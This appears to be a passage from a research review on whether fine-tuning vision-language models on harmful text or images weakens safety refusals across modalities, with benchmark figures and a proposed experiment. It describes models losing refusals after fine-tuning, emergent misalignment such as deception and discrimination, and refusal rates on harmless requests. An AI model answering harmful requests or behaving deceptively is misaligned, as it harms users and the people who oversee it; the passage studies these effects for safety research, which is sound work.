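Qwen3-VL-8B responds safely to about two-thirds of VLSBench, so a drop after training on harmful text would be easy to see. On the HoliSafe subset, the same model's safe-response rate can fall by at most 7.5 points, and LLaVA-OneVision's by at most 0.2. Larger models don't necessarily start out safer. Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe responses to 54.5% of SIUO, more than the 8B version did.

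Some models rarely respond safely to image-grounded harm in ordinary use, but evidently can in some cases when told to be careful. When Hu and colleagues added a written safety instruction to 500 VLSBench requests, safe responses rose from 6.6% to 44.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 13.8% to 53.0% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Harmful text training might remove this ability without changing a model's score without the instruction, so researchers should test each model both ways.

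Another option is to teach image-grounded safety first, as *Compositional Unalignment* did. It paired each of 700 photographs with a harmless question, answered helpfully, and a question that was dangerous only with that photograph, answered with a refusal. After training on these 1,400 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safe responses on SIUO rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's rose from 13.2% to 73.7%. The models refused 7.0% and 6.3% of a separate set of harmless requests, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything.

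If researchers then trained these models on harmful text, a drop in their SIUO scores would be large enough to measure. But refusals learned from 1,400 recent examples may be easier to remove than refusals learned from a developer's full safety training. Qwen3-VL-8B, which already responds safely to most of VLSBench, would be a useful second model for the same experiment.

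## What transfer does and does not show about shared safety

If training on images makes a model less safe with text, it is natural to conclude that both modalities rely on the same safety mechanism. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training in one modality made the model less safe in the other.
2. The damage passed through something that both modalities use.
3. That something is the mechanism that keeps the model safe.
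4. Therefore the two modalities share their safety.

The damage nearly always passed through something shared, but most experiments provide much weaker evidence that safety fell at all, or that the shared part has anything specifically to do with safety.

### Did safety actually fall?

A model that can no longer interpret images won't recognise a dangerous one, and a judge may rate its incoherent answers as harmful. This probably happened with the invented skydiving scene in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*.

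Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures ability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour. They treat a rise in misalignment as doubtful if ability falls by more than five percentage points. After text-only fine-tuning on 13 datasets, Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points of ability on average. Gulati and Raval trained the same model on their portraits, so lost ability may have affected their scores too.

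A model can also keep refusing in different words. Li and colleagues counted refusals with a list of stock phrases and with a judge model, before and after disabling the neurons behind text refusals. The drop in judged refusals divided by the drop in stock-phrase refusals ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across ten models. At 0.09, judged refusals fall by nine points for every 100-point fall in stock-phrase refusals. An experiment that used only the phrase list could report a large transfer of damage when the model had mostly changed its wording.

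Differences in the length of training answers can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

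Rao and colleagues worked with text and one base model, but the problem could easily be worse between modalities. The answers in many image datasets are a word or a short phrase, while chat data contains whole paragraphs. Researchers who compare harmful text with harmful images might really be comparing long answers with short ones.

Even a genuine rise in misalignment doesn't show that the same behaviour crossed over. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of the 13 datasets and also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight open-ended questions that many studies use. They found 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' changes in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change.

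Models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions, although the training raised discrimination by 0.18. A model can therefore be damaged even if its text score is near zero. A model trained on images may also score 40 on both a text test and an image test but be deceptive in one and racist in the other.

### Shared weights and a shared mechanism

If image training damages text-only answers, the damage must lie in the backbone, but the same is true of any habit that carries over from image training. A model trained to answer questions about photographs in French might also start answering typed questions in French, which would not be evidence about safety. The backbone uses many of the same weights for grammar, facts and choosing the next word, so damage can cross between modalities without affecting a mechanism for detecting harm.

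Text and images may also share only the last step, which produces the refusal. Training that damages that step could weaken refusals for both, even if the model recognizes harm in text and images separately.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found signs of damage to a late step in text models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model favoured different words. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher.

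Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This result is weaker than it looks because the final activation almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would repair the preference wherever the damage was.

The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, which is hard to explain if the model had to relearn from scratch what counts as harmful. Starting the reply with an apology also cut the rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. However, a model that has just apologised may refuse almost any request.

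Image training might damage the same late step in a vision-language model, and text refusals would then fall along with image refusals.

### A general habit of answering

Fine-tuning could also make a model more willing to answer everything. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that this is why vision-language models answer harmful requests that include an image. Almost every example in the models' training data gets a full answer, so the models learn to comply whenever there is an image. The researchers call this compliance bias. On their account, the models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

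They first looked for what makes VLGuard, the image safety dataset, effective. They trained four LLaVA models on altered versions of it, each mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples. In one version they swapped the harmful pictures for random harmless ones, and in another they replaced every explained refusal with one plain sentence. Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 96.4% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench and all of those in FigStep. After training on any of the versions, it answered under 0.2% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks and none of the FigStep attacks.

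Swapping the pictures made a difference in only one case, a LLaVA-NeXT model that still answered 38.4% of FigStep prompts. The swap may have removed little of the harmful content, since many of VLGuard's instructions state the harm in words.

The main experiment used only harmless data. Wang, Guan and colleagues took 2,000 conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four released models on the result.

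| Before → after training | MM-SafetyBench attacks answered | FigStep attacks answered | Harmful text questions refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.4% → 5.6% | 100% → 0.2% | 75.5% → 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.8% → 1.8% | 99.8% → 0% | 84.5% → 90.5% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.5% → 3.6% | 99.6% → 3.2% | 41.5% → 67.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 99.9% → 2.6% | 100% → 0% | 58.5% → 65.5% |

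After training on 7,000 examples, of which 2,000 (28.6%) were refusals, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly every attack, and its accuracy on ordinary image questions stayed within about two points of the original. If it had only learned to refuse 28.6% of all requests, it would still have answered about 70% of the attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary questions would have dropped by 15 to 20%. Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that the training only enabled it to refuse them.

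The model may have used a cruder rule, though, such as refusing any image that looks unusual. The attacks have harmful phrases printed in or under a picture, and the refused training questions were about medical images, which are also unusual, though in a different way. On MMInstruct, a set of harmless image questions from outside LLaVA's training data, the share that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fell from 100% to 88.4%. That drop is far too small to explain why the model refused 94% of the attacks. But the researchers didn't test harmless pictures in the same format as the attacks, such as a printed list of steps for baking bread. If the model refused those too, it would not be recognising harm.

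Refusals of harmful text rose much less. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the training removed 94% of the successful MM-SafetyBench attacks but only 27% of the failures to refuse on XSTest. Ordinary VLGuard training brought the model's refusal rate on XSTest to 96.5%. Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of any safety knowledge in their data. Another possibility is that the model's habit of answering depends partly on whether a picture is present, so correcting it with pictures does little for text.

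The proportion of refusals in the training data seems to matter more than their number. When the researchers mixed about 13,000 refusals into LLaVA's full image training data, where they made up 2% of the total, the model still answered 58.9% of MM-SafetyBench prompts and 99.4% of FigStep prompts.

Compliance learned on harmless requests can spread to harmful ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained text models to answer harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's replies to AdvBench averaged 2.82 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary data.

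General compliance partly overlaps with the view that one mechanism serves every modality, because a tendency to answer that governs both text and images is also shared. But a change in that tendency should also affect refusals unrelated to harm. A model might stop saying that a photograph is too blurred to read, or that it can't know next week's lottery numbers. If those refusals remain and only the refusals of harmful requests disappear, general compliance is a poor explanation.

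### When the damage does not cross

A lack of transfer doesn't prove that safety is separate for text and images either, because the training may have been too weak. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless Alpaca examples with and without LoRA.

| Harmful requests answered | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |

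Someone who tested only LoRA training on 100 examples would have concluded that this data was safe. But stronger training can damage the model's general abilities. When all weights were trained on 5,000 examples, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

A LoRA addition may also miss the relevant layers. In EMERGE, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed after training on any of the 13 datasets. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's design may be responsible. Their LoRA matrices reached the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 combine information from different tokens in another way. The model may instead be unusually robust.

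Low starting safety also makes results harder to interpret, though a large enough test can sometimes overcome this. When Li and colleagues disabled the text neurons in GLM-4.1V, its refusal rate fell from 72.5% to 7.5% on openly harmful questions but barely changed on harmful pictures, going from 10.4% to 10.6%. The picture test had 472 requests, so the model refused about 49 at first, and a proportional drop would have left about five. That refusals of pictures did not fall is some evidence that text and image safety are separate in this model, unless it refused those pictures for reasons unrelated to harm.

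The model may also learn to limit its new behaviour to inputs that look like the training data. In two of Wang, Hu and colleagues' runs, the original model refused more than 90% of the harmless training requests, so both runs had to overcome about the same amount of refusal. The trained model answered 5% of AdvBench's harmful requests when a simple surface feature marked out the training requests, and 69% when none did. Each condition had only one run, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

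An attached image is one of the most obvious surface features a training set can have. If a model learned to comply only when an image was attached, it would still refuse harmful text-only requests, even if both modalities used the same refusal mechanism.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with a model that refuses harmful requests in every form. Qwen3-VL-8B is a good candidate because, in Li and colleagues' tests, it refused 97.0% of typed requests, 89.2% of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question, and 95.1% of images with harmful words printed in them.

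Researchers would write each harmful intent in all three forms, using half of the intents for training and half for testing. With 236 test intents, a measured rate of 50% would be accurate to within about six points. They would train one copy of the model on the typed requests and another on the pictures, with identical answers so that length and style could not explain a difference. They would train two more copies on harmless requests in the same formats. Testing every copy on all three forms would fill the four cells of the grid and show whether printed words behave like text or like pictures.

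The researchers would repeat this at several training strengths and with several random seeds. To compare forms with different starting levels, they could use the measure that Domingues and colleagues apply to misalignment:

D = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

Here a is the share of harmful requests answered before training, and a′ is the share answered afterwards. If every reply either answers or refuses, D is the proportion of refusals that the training removed. Suppose the share answered rises from 5% to 62% for typed requests and from 40% to 76% for pictures. The increases are 57 and 36 points, but D is 0.6 in both cases. The share of damage that crosses to the other modality can change with training strength, so the fairest comparison is between runs that did equal damage in the modality they were trained on.

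Freezing one component at a time during fine-tuning would help locate the damage. Freezing the whole backbone would show how much the scores on typed requests vary by chance. Freezing the encoder or the projector would show how much of the safety loss on pictures comes from the path into the backbone. Freezing early, middle and late blocks of the backbone in turn would show whether the damage is in the same layers for text and for pictures.

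Refusal and recognition need separate tests, because a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. To test recognition, researchers could ask the model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did. The test would also have to include harmless requests, since an over-compliant model might say yes every time.

Researchers could also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses one to measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separate inside a model. Li and colleagues warn that a probe may learn topics, such as weapons, instead of safety, so the harmless requests should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. A probe trained on typed requests that also worked on pictures would be direct evidence of shared recognition. They should run the probe at every layer, because *HARC*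 (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Three further controls would test the other explanations. Questions about what each picture shows would detect lost ability. Harmless requests that the original model declines, such as unanswerable questions, would detect general compliance. Typed requests with a blank image attached would show whether the new behaviour depends on a picture being present. The original model needs the blank-image test too, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues found shifts without any training.

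### What each view predicts

| | After training on harmful text | After training on harmful pictures | Refusals unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism serves every modality | D is similar for all three forms | D is similar for all three forms | Mostly hold |
| Safety stays with its modality | Typed and printed requests lose refusals, pictures keep them | Pictures lose refusals, typed and printed requests keep them | Mostly hold |
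| It depends on the route into the backbone | Pictures lose refusals only if the model represents them much like text | Typed requests lose refusals only in the same models | Mostly hold |
| General compliance | All three forms lose refusals | All three forms lose refusals | Fall as well |

The third row needs more than one model, or one model with two different projectors.

The recognition tests would split the first row into two cases. If only the last step is shared, a model trained on harmful text should answer harmful requests in all three forms and still say that they could cause harm. This outcome is plausible because D'Incà and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used refusals of text to steer models toward refusing more image requests. If the model instead began to judge harmful pictures harmless, while still describing them correctly, text and pictures would probably share the recognition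 of harm too.

Fine-tuning on harmful images might teach a model to comply whenever an image is present. The model would then refuse a harmful typed request sent alone but answer the same request with a blank image attached. A test without the blank image could not distinguish this from safety behavior that is separate for text and images.
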